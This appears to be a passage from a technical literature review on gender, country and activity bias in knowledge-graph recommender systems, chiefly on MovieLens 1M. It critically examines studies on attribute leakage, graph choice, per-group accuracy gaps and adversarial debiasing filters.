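One view is that leakage is a privacy problem. Hayder describes an online shop where some customers agree to share their age or gender and others refuse. The shop could train a classifier on the first group and apply it to the second, which would make the refusal meaningless. Judging this problem requires knowing how much an observer learns beyond what they could already guess, and who can see the vectors or lists. By that standard, the ratings reveal the most and the recommendation lists much less.

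Another view is that the vectors simply describe taste. A vector that summarises behaviour well will tend to reveal anything related to that behaviour. A model that learns only from ratings can treat men and women differently only through their ratings, so two viewers who gave the same films the same ratings will get nearly the same vector, whatever their genders. Leakage can occur without prejudice, as it does when no social group is involved. Guo and colleagues trained vectors for 5,407 scientific papers using their authors, citations and subjects. A classifier using those vectors was right 55% of the time about which of 20 conferences had published a paper, against a baseline of 13%.

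This argument is strongest for models that are not given users' gender. In the Spotify experiment, the increase from 82% to 99% came from adding gender to the model, not from people's listening history. The argument also does not prove that a model trained on ratings is fair. A lender that uses postal codes can disadvantage an ethnic group without knowing anyone's ethnicity, and a recommender could similarly exaggerate a difference it learned from ratings.

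To detect that kind of exaggeration, researchers can compare a group's recommendations with its own past choices. Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas (2018), in *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems*, divide the share of a group's choices that fall in a genre by the share of all films in that genre. They calculate this ratio for the ratings and again for the recommendations, and define bias disparity as

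disparity = (ratio in recommendations − ratio in ratings) / ratio in ratings

A value of zero means the recommender has preserved the group's preference. The test covered 1,259 MovieLens 1M users who had rated many action or romance films, and used a recommender that suggests films chosen by similar users. When the results are converted into shares, romance made up 51% of women's choices but 42% of their recommendations, and 29% of men's choices but 14% of their recommendations. The recommender therefore moved women away from the genre stereotypically assigned to them, but the gap between men and women grew from 22 to 28 percentage points because men's recommendations moved even further from romance.

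The researchers repeated the test with equal numbers of men and women and found a similar pattern, so they concluded that the shortage of women in the data was not the cause. But romance made up 46% of women's recommendations in the balanced test, up from 42%, so the shortage may explain nearly half of the shift for women. *Crank up the volume* (2019) applies the same measure to several other algorithms and argues that a recommender is unfair if it distorts one group's tastes more than another's.

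Bias disparity separates taste from amplification better than a gender classifier does, but these results cover only a few genres and do not come from knowledge graph embeddings. They are also group averages. A woman who mostly rates war films might get a vector that resembles the typical man's, and her recommendations could suffer if she shares only some of his tastes. Researchers could check this by comparing the errors in predicted ratings for women misclassified as men with those for other women who rated as many films. *EXTRACT* had both the classifier and the predicted ratings but did not report this comparison.

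Even if a distortion were measured, it would still be unclear how much of it to correct. Beattie and colleagues point out that recommendations based on gendered listening habits may be useful to listeners. In their view, the harm lies in pushing people towards habits they would not otherwise have adopted. Testing for that would require following the same people over time, with and without the recommender's influence, but MovieLens 1M records only what its users rated.

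## Whether the choice of graph changes which films are recommended

A recommender that ranks films by similarity gets those similarities from a graph, and graphs describe some countries and professions in more detail than others. If these differences affect the rankings, a company's choice of graph could influence whose films its customers see.

In *Bias in Knowledge Graphs*, Voit and Paulheim (2021) test this most directly by running the same recommender on five language editions of DBpedia (English, German, French, Italian and Russian). Each edition is built from the infoboxes, the summary panels beside articles, in that language's Wikipedia. Earlier studies had mostly kept one graph and varied the recommender.

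### One recommender, five graphs

The study matched 3,123 films from MovieLens 1M to the English DBpedia and kept the 1,948 that all five DBpedia editions covered. To limit popularity bias, it dropped the top-rated 1% of films. It also dropped users with fewer than 50 ratings and films with no ratings, which left 1,918 films, 3,642 users and 675,960 ratings.

Using the same films throughout makes the comparison fairer, but it hides the simplest way a graph could change recommendations, which is by leaving films out. The Russian edition lacked 28% of the 3,123 films and the French edition lacked 15%. A similarity recommender cannot suggest a film missing from its graph, so in practice the choice of edition could matter more than this experiment can show.

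The film vectors came from RDF2vec, which turns a graph into text by following randomly chosen links from each entity and recording what it passes. A walk from *Blade Runner* might read "Blade Runner, director, Ridley Scott, birthplace, South Shields". Voit and Paulheim generated 500 walks per entity, each up to four steps deep, and gave them to word2vec as if they were sentences. Word2vec then learned a vector of 200 numbers for each entity by predicting its neighbours in the walks. Two films whose walks pass through the same people and places end up with similar vectors. If an edition's infobox doesn't name a film's director, walks from that film cannot reach the director directly, which removes a possible source of similarity to the director's other work.

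To predict how much a user would like an unseen film, the recommender averages the user's past ratings, giving more weight to films that resemble the new one:

score(user, film) = Σ cos(film, i) × rating(user, i) / Σ cos(film, i)

Here i runs over the films the user has rated. Suppose a user gave five stars to one film and two stars to another. Candidate A has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the first and 0.6 to the second, so it scores (4.5 + 1.2) / 1.5 = 3.8. Candidate B has similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 but ranks higher, with a score of (1.5 + 0.2) / 0.4 = 4.25. The score depends only on the relative sizes of a candidate's similarities, so raising them all in proportion does not change it.

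### German films and the English graph

Voit and Paulheim expected each graph to favour films from countries where people speak the graph's language. The table shows the percentage of recommendations that were for films from each country. The expected share is the country's share of the ratings. The last row is what remains after subtracting the shares of the ten countries the paper lists.

| Production country | German graph | French graph | Italian graph | Russian graph | English graph | Expected |
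|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.8 | 75.0 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 74.4 |
| United Kingdom | 13.6 | 14.3 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| France | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Germany | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Italy | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Outside the top ten | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

The expected advantage for films from countries that speak the graph's language did not appear. German films were almost three times as common in recommendations made with the English graph as in those made with the German one. French films were most common with the Russian graph, and Italian films with the German graph. Of the seven listed countries where one of the five graph languages is widely spoken, only the United States and Australia had their films recommended most with a graph in their own language, which is about what chance would produce.

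Russia is not among the ten countries, so we cannot tell from the paper's figures whether the Russian graph favoured Russian films. It may have, since films from countries outside the top ten (last row) received 4.7% of recommendations with the Russian graph and almost none with the English one. For filmmakers from those countries, this difference matters more than the variation of a few percentage points in the American share.

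The choice of benchmark also affects the results. The American share of recommendations was below the share expected from ratings with the German graph and above it with the other four. But American films get more ratings than average, which raises their expected share. They make up at most 72% of the films in the dataset if each film counts once for every country that produced it. American films were slightly over-recommended compared with that share, even with the German graph.

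### Action, comedy and local editors

The mix of recommended genres also changed with the graph. Action films made up 12.9% of recommendations with the Russian graph and 7.4% with the Italian one. Romance made up 8.1% with the Italian graph and 5.2% with the English one. Voit and Paulheim suggest that editors write more about the genres that are popular where they live, which gives those films better descriptions and leads the recommender to favour them. They cite an analysis which found that action films are especially popular in Russia and comedies in Italy.

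The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by counting the facts about each genre in each edition. It also does not fit the results for countries well. German editors are presumably interested in German films, yet the German graph produced some of the lowest recommendations for them. A fuller description also does not necessarily raise a film's score. The score is an average, and the added facts could make the film more similar to titles the user disliked as well as to ones the user liked.

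The paper gives action films a share of 0.010 with the French graph, which is probably a misprint. Their share with the other graphs ranges from 0.074 to 0.129. The ten genres in the French column add up to 0.745, while the other columns total between 0.844 and 0.906. If the true figure were 0.100, the French total would be 0.835, much closer to the rest.

The expected genre shares are also doubtful. In one of the paper's tables, crime has only 4% as many ratings as drama, but in another, its expected share is 23% of drama's. This discrepancy does not affect comparisons between graphs, but it makes differences from the expected shares less reliable.

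### Whether the differences could be chance

To check that the differences were not random, Voit and Paulheim used a chi-squared test, which adds up

(observed recommendations − expected recommendations)² / expected recommendations

over every category and graph. A large total means that the recommendations differ from the expected shares by more than chance would explain. All the results they present passed at the 5% level.

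The test does not show whether the choice of graph changes which films are recommended, because it compares each graph's recommendations with the ratings rather than with the other graphs' recommendations. Five graphs that produced identical recommendations would still pass if those recommendations contained too many American films compared with the ratings.

It also treats every recommendation as independent evidence, although all 3,642 users' lists come from the same table of similarities between films. The paper doesn't give the length of the lists, but ten films each would make 36,420 recommendations. If those were independent, a departure of 0.2 percentage points in the German share would be statistically significant. Yet a single German film that appeared on a fifth of the lists would make up 2% of all recommendations, nearly the whole gap between the German and English graphs. The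 data included only 69 German films, and some were co-productions that also counted for other countries.

RDF2vec adds randomness through both its walks and its training, so two embeddings of the same graph would recommend somewhat different films. The paper reports one result per edition, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference between the German and English graphs comes from this randomness. Repeating each run several times would be a better check than the chi-squared test.

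### Language, size and links

Even if the differences are real, language may not be the cause. The Italian edition had about 24,000 films, the German 19,000, the French 16,000 and the Russian 15,000. The editions also differ in how many facts, and what kinds, they give about each film. Voit and Paulheim attribute the German graph's better accuracy to denser links around its films, but they report no link counts. Deleting random links from the German graph until it was as sparse as the Russian one would help separate the effect of density from that of language.

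Accuracy was low with every graph. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.047 with the German graph, 0.044 with the French and English ones, 0.042 with the Italian and 0.034 with the Russian. Even with the German graph, only about one recommendation in 18 was a film the user had rated positively in the test data. The paper later calls the French graph the best, although the German graph ranks first in the paper's table. The French graph led in five of the ten genres when the researchers tested each genre separately. The Russian graph, the worst overall, did best on crime films.

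The French and English graphs had the same F1 score but recommended different films. British films made up 14.3% of recommendations with the French graph and 10.8% with the English one, while German films made up 1.8% and 3.4%.

### Recommenders that also learn from other people's ratings

Voit and Paulheim chose a simple recommender in which the graph determines every similarity. Many systems also learn from other users' ratings, so the graph has less influence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KG4RecEval*, tested ten such systems by removing the graph's facts and leaving only the ratings. On MovieLens 1M, six of the ten ranked films about as well or better without the facts.

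They also replaced the head, relation and tail of each fact with random ones, so that a film's director might become "historical film". Across four datasets of films, books and music, nine of the ten systems stayed between 87% and 102% of their original accuracy, no matter how many facts they scrambled. The remaining system, KGIN, got steadily worse. Graphs had more influence on recommendations for new users with few ratings, but didn't always improve them.

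In *The Effect of Semantic Knowledge Graph Richness on Embedding Based Recommender Systems* (2024), Di Scala, Wang and Brewster took the opposite approach and added facts. They built seven graphs from MovieLens 1M and Wikidata. The simplest contained only users, ratings and films. Richer ones added users' details and each film's genre, cast, director and writers, and the richest added links such as "likes" and "favourite film", computed from the ratings. The table shows the percentage of users with at least one correct recommendation in their top ten films. It covers two recommenders that combine a graph with ratings (KGIN and KTUP) and four plain embedding methods.

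| Method | Users, ratings and films only | With user and film details | With computed "likes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGIN | 75.4 | 75.3 | 75.5 |
| KTUP | 62.7 | 58.3 | 55.9 |
| TransE | 12.6 | 11.2 | 81.7 |
| DistMult | 1.8 | 10.4 | 92.2 |
| RotatE | 39.4 | 50.4 | 20.9 |
| SimplE | 27.1 | 5.8 | 93.3 |

Di Scala and colleagues conclude that richer graphs greatly improve the plain embeddings, but TransE gained nothing from details such as directors and actors. It improved sharply when the graph included the computed links, which repeat information from the ratings. The team does not report excluding the test ratings when computing these links. If it included them, the richest graph contained information from the ratings used to test the recommendations.

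The graphs' design may also explain part of the jump. In the simplest graph, users connect to films only through ratings, so "likes" is the first direct link between them. Also, instead of using each method's score function, the team ranked films by the cosine similarity between user and film vectors, which is a poor way to read TransE's predictions.

Both studies measured only accuracy, which leaves two possibilities. If a system remains accurate when the graph's facts are scrambled, it may not be using the graph, in which case gaps in the graph can hardly affect its recommendations. It may instead use the graph to choose among films that suit the user equally well, in which case a different graph could change whose films are recommended without changing the accuracy. The identical F1 scores of the French and English graphs show that this can happen, at least in a simple recommender.

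### Who directed the recommended films

Voit and Paulheim's results suggest that changing the graph can change which films a recommender shows. They are not evidence of social bias against women or any ethnic group, because production country and genre describe films rather than people. A film made in Germany, for example, may have a director from anywhere. Voit and Paulheim proposed extending their method to the gender of directors and producers. No study published since 2021 appears to have done this while varying the graph, but several have measured part of what such a study would need.

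Women are already underrepresented before any graph is involved. According to Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating Group Exposure for Item Providers in Recommendation*, women directed 10% of the films in their version of MovieLens 1M, and those films received 7% of the ratings. A recommender trained only on ratings gave them 5% or 6% of the exposure. Exposure here is a share of the list that gives higher positions more weight:

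exposure = Σ (1 / log₂(position + 1)) for films by women / the same sum for all films

In a list of ten, the first film accounts for 22% of the exposure and the tenth for 6%.

These starting figures depend on how researchers label directors. *A Cost-Sensitive Meta-Learning Strategy for Fair Provider Exposure in Recommendation* (2024) counts only 6.3% of the films and 3.6% of the ratings in MovieLens 1M as belonging to women. The two counts differ by more than the drop in exposure that Marras and colleagues found, so comparisons between graphs would have to use the same labels.

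The film data in *MOReGIn* (2024) is similarly uneven by origin, with 72% of the representation North American and 23% European. Origin is also linked to genre, as ratings of North American films lean towards action and ratings of European films lean towards comedy. Voit and Paulheim's country and genre results may therefore partly reflect the same shift.

*Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) compared more than twenty recommendation algorithms on MovieLens 1M, after adding directors' gender and production countries to the data. It measured "commonality", the probability that every user becomes familiar with a category such as films by women. Personalised algorithms generally scored low, and the more accurate algorithms tended to score lower. However, the measure multiplies the probabilities for all users, so even if each of 6,040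 users had a 99% chance of becoming familiar with films by women, the product would be practically zero. A low score therefore does not mean that films by women are rare in the recommendations. The study also did not test different graphs.

Balloccu, Boratto and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is Power, Understanding is Impact*, came closer to testing whether the choice of graph matters. They combined MovieLens 1M with a graph from DBpedia, added directors' gender, and compared exposure across recommenders, including some that use graph embeddings. They found that methods with similar accuracy can differ on other goals. But they used only one film graph and discarded any film missing from it, so their study cannot show whether a different graph would have changed the recommendations.

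### An experiment that would settle the question

To test whether the graph changes which films are recommended, researchers could keep the ratings, films and recommender fixed and change only the facts in the graph. One version of the graph would lose half its facts about films by women. A second would lose the same number of facts about films by men, matched to the films by women on genre, popularity and how much the original graph recorded about them. A third would lose the same number of facts at random, to show the effect of a sparser graph.

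They would train each version perhaps ten times and measure the exposure of films by women in each run. If exposure fell in the first version by much more than it varied between repeated runs, and did not fall in the other two, the missing facts would be the cause. If exposure stayed below these films' share of the catalogue by the same amount in every version, the ratings or the algorithm would be a more likely explanation. They should estimate uncertainty by resampling films or directors rather than treating every recommendation as independent. If women directed between 6% and 10% of Voit and Paulheim's 1,918 films, they would have about 120 to 190 to study, enough to detect a large effect but perhaps not a small one.

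Researchers could use the same runs to measure the graph, the vectors and the recommendations together, which no study has yet done. For each version of the graph, they would test how accurately a classifier can identify the director's gender from the film vectors, and whether exposure changes when that accuracy changes. They should repeat the experiment with a recommender that also learns from ratings, since the graph may matter much less to its recommendations.

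Researchers would need to compare each viewer's recommendations with that viewer's own ratings, because averages over all users would not be enough. Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found in *Oh, Behave!* that music recommenders that preserved the average proportions of American and local music did not necessarily match the mix of countries that individual users listened to. A film recommender could likewise give women directors their usual share overall while showing fewer of their films to the viewers who watch them most.

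Deleting half the facts about a group of films would show whether a graph can affect exposure, but real graphs may have smaller gaps. Repeating the measurement on the five DBpedia editions and Wikidata, this time keeping the films that some of them omit, would show how much the choice of graph matters in practice.

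## Whether some groups of viewers get worse recommendations

Women make up 28% of the viewers in MovieLens 1M, so a recommender could serve them much worse than men with little effect on its average accuracy. If a change to the system lowered accuracy by 5 points for women and raised it by 2 for men, the average would stay about the same. Researchers can detect this only by scoring each group's recommendations separately. Several have done so for recommenders that use knowledge graphs, but it is harder to tell whether the graph causes the differences they found.

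### Scoring a list of ten films

The usual test hides some of the films each viewer has rated, trains on the rest, and checks whether the hidden films appear in the viewer's top ten. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) gives credit for each hidden film on the list, with more credit for higher positions, and divides the total by the best score possible for that viewer:

NDCG = Σ 1 / log₂(position + 1) over the hidden films on the list / the same sum for a perfect list

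Suppose a viewer has three hidden films, and the list ranks one of them first and another fourth. The credit is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43. A perfect list would rank all three at the top and score 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so the NDCG is 1.43 / 2.13 = 0.67. The gender gap is the men's average NDCG minus the women's.

This gap is easy to misread because men and women rate different numbers of films. Popov (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Recommender Systems*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, counts 751,192 MovieLens 1M ratings by 4,331 men and 245,832 by 1,709 women, or about 173 per man and 144 per woman. If an experimenter hides a fifth of each person's ratings, the average man has about 35 hidden films and the average woman 29, so ten films chosen at random would include about 20% more of the man's. NDCG can therefore favour men even if the system recommends films at random. Dividing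 by the best possible score does not correct for this, because that score is the same for everyone with at least ten hidden films.

Recall, the share of a viewer's hidden films that appear on the list, can be biased in the opposite direction, against viewers with more hidden films. A list of ten can include all of one viewer's eight hidden films but at most half of another's twenty.

### A gap on MovieLens but not on LastFM

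The clearest figures come from *Post Processing Recommender Systems with Knowledge Graphs for Recency, Popularity, and Diversity* (2022), which tested a recommender called PGPR. PGPR learns to find a path through the graph from a viewer to a film, and the path also serves as an explanation, such as "you watched another film by this director". On MovieLens 1M, its average NDCG was 0.33, and the average for men was 0.034 higher than for women, a statistically significant difference.

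On LastFM, a music dataset, the gap was 0.001 in women's favour and not significant. Accuracy was lower there (0.14), but a gap of the same relative size as on MovieLens would still have been about 0.014. Women were only 25% of LastFM listeners, a smaller share than on MovieLens, so a shortage of women does not by itself produce a gap. The MovieLens gap may be due more to the number of hidden films. Men's NDCG on MovieLens was about 11% higher than women's, and the difference in hidden films could explain all of that.

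The team also tried reordering PGPR's lists to give better explanations. When they favoured varied types of explanation and well-known connecting entities, the MovieLens gap grew from 0.034 to 0.048 and average NDCG fell to 0.31. They had used the same data to train three recommenders without a graph, which had average NDCGs of 0.32 or 0.33. But they reported the gender gap only for PGPR and its reordered versions, so their results cannot show whether the graph made the gap larger or smaller.

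Balloccu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on the PGPR experiment, then compared six recommenders on MovieLens 1M and a sample of 4,817 LastFM users. Three (PGPR, UCPR and CAFE) follow paths through the graph. The others (CKE, CFKG and KGAT) use the graph to shape their vectors and produce no explanations for their recommendations. The researchers divided users into men and women, and separately into seven age bands.

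All six recommenders had gaps in NDCG between groups of viewers, and the pattern was similar for gender and age. The team describe the gaps as low, but the differences between the best-served and worst-served groups were statistically significant. On MovieLens, the average NDCG was 0.26 to 0.28 for the path methods and 0.26 to 0.29 for the others, so neither type was clearly better overall.

The gender gaps were larger in coverage, the share of the catalogue that the system recommends to at least one person. The gap was 8.4 percentage points for PGPR, 6 for KGAT, 4.5 for UCPR and 3.2 for CAFE. Balloccu and colleagues conclude that the path methods were less fair on this measure, but two of the three, UCPR and CAFE, had smaller gaps than KGAT. There are two and a half times as many men as women, so men's lists would together include more films even if the system treated everyone alike.

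PGPR and CAFE produced about equally good explanations for men and women. UCPR could explain only 61% of its MovieLens recommendations, and that share differed by 12 percentage points between men and women. The researchers suspect that the uneven numbers of men and women in the data caused the gaps in explanation quality.

All six recommenders in this study use a graph, so the study does not show whether graph-based methods treat groups better or worse than methods without one. Balloccu and colleagues left that comparison for future work.

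### The popularity list that suits men

Popov compared the two kinds, using MovieLens 1M and a graph of facts about its films. The table shows average recall for lists of ten recommended films. ItemKNN recommends films whose ratings resemble those of films the viewer already rated. PFCN-PMF is trained to hide viewers' gender.

| Recommender | Uses a knowledge graph | Recall, men | Recall, women |
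|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | no | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| ItemKNN | no | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| PFCN-PMF | no | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| CKE | yes | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| CFKG | yes | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| RippleNet | yes | 5.7% | 6.0% |

The popularity list, which uses no graph or vectors, has the largest gap between men and women. It shows everyone the same films, largely men's favourites, apart from any they have already rated. Personalised recommendations mostly removed women's disadvantage.

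With all three graph-based models, women had slightly higher recall than men. This is weak evidence that the graph helps women, because the models differ in many other ways and each figure comes from the model's best run. Men generally did better on most of the other measures, as expected if they had more hidden films. Women got better recommendations from ItemKNN, which has no graph, than from any of the graph-based models, so a small gap between men and women does not mean that women get good recommendations.

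Popov also ranked the models on six measures that compare predicted ratings for men and women. CFKG was the fairest of the graph-based models and ItemKNN the least fair of all. But these models produce scores for ranking films, not ratings, and the results look like a product of how Popov converted the scores to the one-to-five scale. The gender difference in overestimated ratings was 0.004 for CFKG and 0.75 for ItemKNN, while the difference in underestimated ratings was 0.77 for CFKG and 0.02 for ItemKNN. CFKG's scores evidently landed near the bottom of the scale, so it rarely overestimated ratings for either gender and the difference was small. ItemKNN's scores evidently landed near the top, which kept the difference in its underestimates small for the same reason.

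According to Popov's thesis, *Fair Representation Learning in Knowledge-aware Recommendation* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) showed that these models can pick up sensitive information from the graph. Popov reports that the paper also proposed a model that accounts for how sensitive attributes influence one another, and that this model improved fairness while staying accurate. Popov's own experiments did not test what the vectors contain. The graph in the thesis describes films rather than viewers, so it could help reveal a viewer's gender only through the films that person rated.

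### Active and inactive customers

*Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs* (Fu, Xian and colleagues, 2020) divided customers in four sets of Amazon purchases into active (the 5% who bought the most) and inactive (everyone else). With PGPR, active customers' NDCG was 1.5 to 2.3 times that of inactive customers.

Fu and colleagues blame this partly on the paths. Inactive customers have fewer kinds of path connecting them to products, for instance through a shared brand or another customer's purchases. The team measured this variety with Simpson's index, the probability that two of a customer's paths, chosen at random, are of different kinds:

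diversity = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here n is the number of paths of one kind and N is the total. A customer with eight paths of one kind and two of another scores 0.36, and one with five of each scores 0.56.

Their remedy reorders the trained recommender's suggestions without changing the recommender itself. It gives each candidate a fairness score that is higher for varied paths and for kinds of path that are rare in the customer's history. An optimisation program then picks the ten products that have the highest total recommendation score while keeping the gaps between active and inactive customers smaller than they were originally. The final order depends on a mixture of the recommendation and fairness scores. The table shows NDCG for PGPR, in percent, before and after reordering.

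| Products | Inactive customers | Active customers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs and vinyl | 6.5 → 7.7 | 14.9 → 15.1 | 8.4 → 7.4 |
| Clothing | 2.8 → 3.1 | 4.2 → 3.3 | 1.4 → 0.2 |
| Beauty | 5.2 → 5.5 | 9.8 → 9.8 | 4.5 → 4.3 |
| Mobile phones | 4.9 → 5.3 | 7.6 → 7.8 | 2.7 → 2.6 |

Recommendations for inactive customers improved in all four sets. The gap between active and inactive customers shrank by far the most for Clothing, the example that Fu and colleagues single out, but about three quarters of that change came from worse recommendations for active customers. The gap shrank by 12% for CDs and by 5% or 6% for the other two. The CD figures may contain a copying error, because the paper lists exactly the same scores for PGPR and another recommender for inactive customers before the change.

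Fu and colleagues grouped customers by activity rather than by a social attribute because people often prefer not to disclose their gender, age or race. They also argue that poorer customers tend to buy less. But their groups are based only on purchases, so the results do not show that the system serves poor people, or any other social group, worse. The inactive group is also the majority, at 95% of customers. Active customers probably have more hidden purchases for a list to match, which would raise their NDCG, as it can for men on MovieLens.

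Women in MovieLens 1M rate fewer films on average than men, which could explain part of a gender gap in recommendation quality. Comparing men and women who rated the same number of films would remove that part.

### Graph neural networks without a knowledge graph

Some "graph-based" recommenders use graphs of users' activity rather than knowledge graphs. *A Comparative Analysis of Bias Amplification in Graph Neural Network Approaches* (Chizari, Shoeibi and Moreno-García, 2022) tested three graph neural networks and four other recommenders on MovieLens 100K and LastFM. The networks used graphs that link users to the films they rated or the artists they played, with no facts about directors or genres, so the results don't measure the influence of a knowledge graph.

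The paper measures gender bias by how much the distribution of predicted scores differs between men and women. On MovieLens, the graph neural networks had less gender bias than the other methods, while on LastFM all seven methods had more similar levels of bias. SGL, one of the graph neural networks, had the least bias on both datasets. But similar scores do not guarantee equally good recommendations, and the paper reports accuracy only for all users combined, so its figures don't show whether men or women get worse recommendations.

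Chizari and colleagues conclude that graph neural networks amplify some biases, mainly a lack of variety in the items they recommend, but this depends on the network. In top-ten lists on MovieLens, the average recommended film had 312 ratings with LightGCN, the highest of the seven methods, and 209 with SGL, the lowest. The paper also does not show amplification, because it compares the methods with one another rather than with the bias already in the ratings.

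### Separating the graph from the ratings

Researchers can attribute a gap between groups to the knowledge graph only if they run the same recommender with and without the graph's facts and measure the quality of each group's recommendations both times. Otherwise the gap could come from the ratings, since men supply most of them and the film vectors will fit men's tastes more closely even without a graph.

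Zhang and colleagues did the first half of this test by removing the graph's facts from ten recommenders, including three that Balloccu and colleagues tested. On MovieLens 1M, accuracy (the average of 1/position for the first hidden film) rose from 0.729 to 0.735 for CKE, from 0.731 to 0.734 for CFKG and from 0.734 to 0.738 for KGAT. Because the facts made so little difference, any gender gaps in these three recommenders probably come mainly from the ratings. But these figures are averages over all viewers, so they could hide a loss for women offset by a smaller gain for men.

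Popov came closest to the full test. CKE's training loss has one part for the ratings and one for the graph, and Popov retrained the model with the graph part multiplied by 0, 0.5, 1 (the standard weight), 1.5 or 2. At 0, the graph's facts no longer shape the film vectors. Men's recall was significantly lower at weights below 1 than at 1, whereas women's recall rose when the weight was 0. If this holds up, the graph helped CKE recommend films to men and slightly harmed its recommendations to women.

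The thesis tested men and women separately, though, and did not test whether the gap between them changed. Women's results also varied more from run to run. With RippleNet, the pattern for men was reversed, and they got better recommendations with the weight at zero than at higher weights. But RippleNet follows links in the graph to make its recommendations, so setting the weight to zero does not remove the graph.

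A knowledge graph's effect on recommendations may depend less on viewers' gender than on how much information their ratings already provide. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Nodes Benefit Equally from Knowledge Graphs?*, compared thirteen existing graph-based recommenders with LightGCN, which uses only ratings. On MovieLens 1M, eight of the thirteen had lower recall than LightGCN. On Book-Crossing, where users have about two recorded interactions each, eleven had higher recall.

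Their own system, AdaKG, decides how much to use the graph for each user. It makes a vector from the ratings and another that includes the graph's facts, and adds them:

user vector = ratings vector + α × graph vector

To set α, AdaKG nudges the initial vectors in the direction that most weakens the ranking, then measures how far the user's final ratings vector moves. Users whose vectors move further get a larger α. Park and colleagues argue that this works better than counting ratings, because a user with many inconsistent ratings can still be hard to predict. AdaKG had the highest recall of the fifteen systems on MovieLens 1M, at 21.1%, compared with 18.6% for LightGCN.

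The study does not compare men with women, but its method could be used to do so. If a model trained mostly on men's ratings represents women less reliably, women should have larger values of α on average than men with the same number of ratings. Setting α to zero for everyone when making the final lists would then show which group's recommendations worsen more without the graph.

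## Whether removing sensitive information makes recommendations fairer

Bose and Hamilton imagine a film service with a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". They argue that someone who presses it expects the same recommendations whatever their gender. They try to provide this by removing gender from the user's vector, and several later teams have used similar methods. Most of these methods make gender harder to guess from the vectors, usually with some loss of accuracy. It is less clear whether they make recommendations fairer, because many of the teams never examined the lists of recommended items.

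### The independence argument

The argument starts with a user vector that is statistically independent of gender, so that knowing the vector gives no help in guessing the gender. If a film's score depends on the user only through that vector, the score must be independent of gender too:

if z ⊥ g and score = f(z, film), then score ⊥ g

Here z is the user's vector, g is the user's gender and ⊥ means "is independent of". Checking vectors takes much less work than checking scores, because a service could have millions of user–film scores but only one vector per user. Independence also implies demographic parity, so if the service recommends every film that scores above some threshold, each film will go to the same share of men and women.

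The argument is valid, but its conclusion differs from what the button's label suggests. A model trained only on ratings already treats men and women alike in one sense, since people with the same ratings get nearly the same vector. Independence is a stronger condition that requires women as a group to get the same distribution of scores as men, even if the two groups rated different films. If a woman who loves romance films presses the button to stop the service from making assumptions about her, the service may also discard part of what it learned from her own ratings.

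### Filters and an adversary

To make the vectors independent of sensitive attributes, Bose and Hamilton train a small neural network, called a filter, for each attribute. A filter takes a user's vector and returns an altered one. If someone wants the service to ignore both gender and age, the system averages the outputs of the two filters. Each training step uses a random set of attributes so that the filters learn to work in combination.

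Another network, the adversary, tries to guess each attribute from the filtered vector. Training adjusts the vectors and filters to minimise

L = L_rating + λ × Σ log p

L_rating is the ordinary loss for predicting ratings. The sum runs over the chosen attributes, p is the probability that the adversary assigns to the user's true value, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the adversary assigns a 90% probability to a woman being a woman, log p is −0.11. If it assigns only 50%, log p is −0.69, so making the attribute harder to predict lowers the loss. The adversary trains to raise p and takes five steps for each step of the main model.

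In theory, if λ is large enough and the adversary always performs as well as possible, no information about the attribute remains. But a filter that returned the same vector for everyone would also achieve this, so λ has to stay low enough for the predictions to be useful.

To test the filters on MovieLens 1M, Bose and Hamilton trained a new classifier on the filtered vectors of 90% of the users and used it to predict the gender of the rest. They measured its success by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The AUC was 0.712 without filters, 0.532 with filters trained to remove only gender, and 0.511 with filters trained to remove gender, age and occupation together. With about 600 test users, chance alone could move the AUC by 0.05, so a little information about gender may remain.

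RMSE rose from 0.865 to 1.01 stars when the training removed all three attributes. This is a 17% increase, although the paper puts the loss of accuracy at roughly 10% for MovieLens and a Reddit dataset. The age classifier scored 0.313 on the filtered vectors, below the 0.367 it would have scored by always guessing the most common age band. It may have trained badly, so its low score is poor evidence that the training removed the information about age.

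The filters worked less well on an extract of Freebase, where the team treated three labels, such as "award nominee", as sensitive. The AUC for guessing the labels fell from at least 0.97 to between 0.77 and 0.81, while the average rank of the correct entity in link prediction worsened from 285 to 542. Training a separate model for each label hid the labels almost as well and worsened the average rank only to 320. This is a harder test than hiding a film viewer's gender, because the labels describe what kind of thing an entity is, which is useful for most predictions about it.

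Bose and Hamilton also worry about who would use the button to remove sensitive information from their recommendations. If women press it more often than men, women will bear more of the loss in accuracy.

### Pushing guesses towards an even split

Unlike film ratings, knowledge graphs such as Wikidata explicitly state people's gender, so the obvious first step is to delete those statements. Fisher and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their 2020 paper by deleting all the triples about gender, religion, ethnicity and nationality from a small Freebase extract and retraining TransE. A neural network could then guess people's gender from their vectors 85.3% of the time, down from 99.0%. Always guessing the more common gender would have been right 76.7% of the time. For ethnicity, the network was still right 42% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing the most common answer.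 Related facts, such as the languages a person speaks, probably revealed the deleted attributes.

Their own method keeps the gender triples and uses them to detect the information it needs to remove. The model scores each person as male and as female, converts the scores into probabilities, and adds a penalty for any departure from an even split:

L = L_triples + w × KL(even split, predicted probabilities)

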